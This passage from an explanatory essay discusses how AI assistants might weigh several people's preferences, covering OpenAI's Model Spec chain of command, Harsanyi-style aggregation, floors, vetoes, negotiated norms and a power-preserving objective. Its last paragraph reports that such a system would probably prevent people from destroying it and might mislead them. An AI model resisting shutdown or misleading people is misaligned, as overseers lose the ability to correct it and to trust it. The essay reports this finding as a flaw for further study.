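AI companies also give some parties priority over others, but they rank instructions instead of outcomes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are root rules, which nobody can override; OpenAI's system-level rules; instructions from developers who build products on the model; instructions from users; and guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. When instructions conflict, the higher level prevails, and within a level a later message replaces an earlier one.

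According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the 29 October 2026 revision organizes this guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

This resembles a priority order with the developer in Alice's place, except that in a priority order the developer's slightest preference would override the user's. Under the Spec, the developer's instructions set limits and the user directs the model within them. If a travel company tells its assistant to discuss only travel, Alice can still choose any trip she likes.

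The chain of command resolves conflicts according to who gave an instruction and when, without aggregating preferences or using anyone's utilities. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The revised Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. An assistant that maximized inferred utilities would often treat its predictions this way.

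OpenAI still wants a model to weigh how reversible and proportionate a task's side effects are against finishing quickly, but this doesn't set one user's gain against another's loss. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which he says emphasizes character and virtue. As he describes them, neither approach is a formula for adding up utilities.

A chain of command settles conflicts between levels better than conflicts between equals. If Alice and Bob type into the same conversation, both have a user's authority. If she asks for the concert and he then asks for the hike, his request replaces hers under the rule about later messages, so whoever types last gets their way. A developer who wants something fairer has to add an instruction, such as asking both people to confirm a booking.

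A chain of command violates Harsanyi's completeness premise, since instructions don't rank every pair of lotteries. It can also override Alice and Bob when they agree, if what they both want breaks a higher rule. That violates the Pareto condition if they are the only principals, but not necessarily if OpenAI and the developer are principals too.

Hard rules also need a limit on how much risk of breaking them is acceptable. If an assistant may not accept any risk, its preferences violate continuity, and it can do very little, because most actions carry some tiny risk. If it accepts risks below a set limit, its preferences can violate independence, as those of an assistant with a guaranteed minimum do.

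### Guaranteed minimums and vetoes

Suppose the assistant maximizes the unweighted sum of everyone's expected utilities, except that it always prefers a lottery that gives each person an expected utility of at least 0.35 to one that doesn't.

| Lottery | Alice | Bob | Sum | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | No |
| Boat trip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Even chance of museum or hike | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.05 | Yes |
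| Even chance of boat trip or hike | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | No |

The assistant prefers the boat trip to the museum. By independence, it should still prefer the boat trip when each is replaced by an even chance of that outing or the hike, but its preference reverses. The chance of the hike raises Bob's prospects enough to make the museum acceptable and lowers Alice's enough to rule out the boat trip.

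This assistant still satisfies strong Pareto, because a change that helps one person and hurts nobody can't take a lottery below the floor. Its favourite lottery is about a 93% chance of the museum and a 7% chance of the hike, which gives Bob exactly 0.35. It strictly prefers this lottery to either outing alone, just as the product rule preferred a coin toss. The lottery maximizes a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is 0.875 times Bob's, so the floor has the same effect here as giving Bob a little more weight. The floor would have no effect on a menu where the plain sum already gave him 0.35.

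The floor also makes the assistant's ranking violate continuity. If we add any further chance of the museum to this favourite lottery, however small, Bob's expected utility falls below 0.35 and the assistant ranks the mixture below the boat trip.

Bob may not find this guarantee very reassuring, because about 93% of the time he ends up at the museum, which is worth only 0.3 to him. The developer could apply the floor to outcomes instead, by subtracting 0.2 from the sum whenever an outing is worth less than 0.35 to someone. The boat trip then scores 1, the museum 0.9, and the concert and hike 0.8 each. This assistant satisfies the expected-utility axioms but violates the Pareto condition. It books the boat trip even though Alice and Bob both prefer a 65% chance of the museum and a 35% chance of the hike.

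A veto lets people enforce a minimum themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. One justification is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Another is that everyone might prefer to allow vetoes once they understood the benefits and drawbacks.

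If Alice and Bob may each veto one outing, and each vetoes their least favourite, the museum and the boat trip remain. Neither has to assign numbers to the outings. But if they can veto as many outings as they like, each has a reason to veto everything except their favourite, and nothing remains. An assistant that ranks one option above another only when nobody objects respects unanimity but gives up completeness, because it can't rank any two of the four outings.

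### Norms instead of aggregate preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the copyright example to distinguish three kinds of preference that developers often conflate. Welfare preferences are about how outcomes affect one's own life, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to them most naturally. All-things-considered preferences also include moral and social concerns. Elicited preferences are whatever a developer collects during training, and may be neither. When users report that they would enjoy copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out what they would think if they also considered the law and the writers' rights.

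Many of the judgments that developers collect, such as whether a response is harmful, aren't about the annotators' own welfare. If most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgments will probably cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. A defender of Harsanyi could accept much of this as evidence that pooled answers measure utility poorly, and still favor maximizing a weighted sum of utilities if we could measure them.

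One argument against a single powerful system that tries to satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences is that its task would be intractable. It would have to infer billions of people's preferences and coordinate production to satisfy them. Austrian economists raised the same problem against central planning. Even with complete information, optimal planning under uncertainty can require enormous computation, and for some versions no algorithm exists. Markets can sometimes coordinate production with exponentially less computation.

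Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other argument is political. They think no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, because developers depend on investors and on the governments that regulate them. Trying to build one would also concentrate immense power, and they expect the system to impose its creators' values on everyone else.

Both arguments are much weaker against an assistant that chooses among four outings for two users. It can compare the options easily, and Alice and Bob have good reason to buy an assistant that treats them impartially.

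Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate norms for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user without harming others, and if a choice is hard, it should inform the user instead of pretending to know which option is best. People can agree on requirements like these without agreeing on how to compare everyone's gains and losses. If they can't agree on norms either, a developer could use the norms they would hypothetically accept. If their systems barely affect each other, they could each have their own norms.

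Alice and Bob might agree to take turns choosing the outing. This gives up the premise that the assistant ranks every lottery, because it can book the choice of whoever's turn it is this Saturday without judging whether a concert is better than a hike.

### Gains that a norm can miss

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that such a norm may miss gains that everyone would want. Taking turns over 20 weekends produces ten concerts and ten hikes, which gives Alice and Bob a total of 10 each if each person's utilities add up from week to week. Thirteen museum visits and seven hikes would give her 10.4 and him 10.9. The earlier result about efficient policies implies that, if Alice and Bob agree on the facts and the assistant can randomize, the same problem arises under any norm whose results don't maximize a weighted sum with positive weights: the assistant could help one of them without hurting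 the other.

One answer is that a standard of rightness, which determines which results are better, differs from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. The best procedure by a given standard may not include that standard at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this distinction to AI, arguing that developers should pick whichever aggregation procedure best serves their standards, given practical limits and available information.

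In this example, the assistant can't find the better plan unless it learns how much each person values the museum, which taking turns doesn't require, and both may have reasons to mislead it. If answering enough questions lowered each person's utility by 1, the better plan would leave Alice with 9.4 and Bob with 9.9, so even someone who cared only about the sum would have them take turns. The norm could also allow exceptions whenever both people agree, so that they could still benefit from better plans they notice themselves.

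This answer supports using norms to run an assistant, but it doesn't show that the weighted sum is the wrong standard for judging those norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to go further and ground the norms in fair agreement, because they doubt that people will ever agree on one scale for ranking all consequences. They lean towards requiring reasons that no one could reasonably reject, but they don't settle what makes an agreement fair.

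Alice and Bob may need an answer to that question. Fourteen museum visits and six hikes would be worth 11.2 to Alice and 10.2 to Bob. Both would also prefer this plan to taking turns, but Alice prefers it to the plan with thirteen museum visits, while Bob prefers the plan with thirteen. A weighted sum wouldn't decide between these plans either, because they tie at the only weights that make either of them optimal.

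### Counting power instead of utility

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that an AI system should promote people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, whatever their actual goals are. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so four goals give two bits. If Alice has I₁ bits and Bob has I₂, their combined power is −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂)), where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has less. With ξ = 1, two bits each gives a score of 1, while three bits for Alice and one for Bob gives about 0.68. If both start with one bit, no increase in Alice's power can make up for taking Bob's last bit. Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective avoids utility monsters, because each goal contributes a number between 0 and 1. It gives up the premise that unanimous preferences must be respected.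 If Alice and Bob both want only the museum, the system may still prefer a weekend that offers three other outings over one that offers only the museum. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to follow instructions and usually allow people to pause it, but they also find that it would probably prevent people from destroying it and might mislead them about how others will behave. They have not yet tested the proposal empirically, and they call for independent attempts to find its faults.
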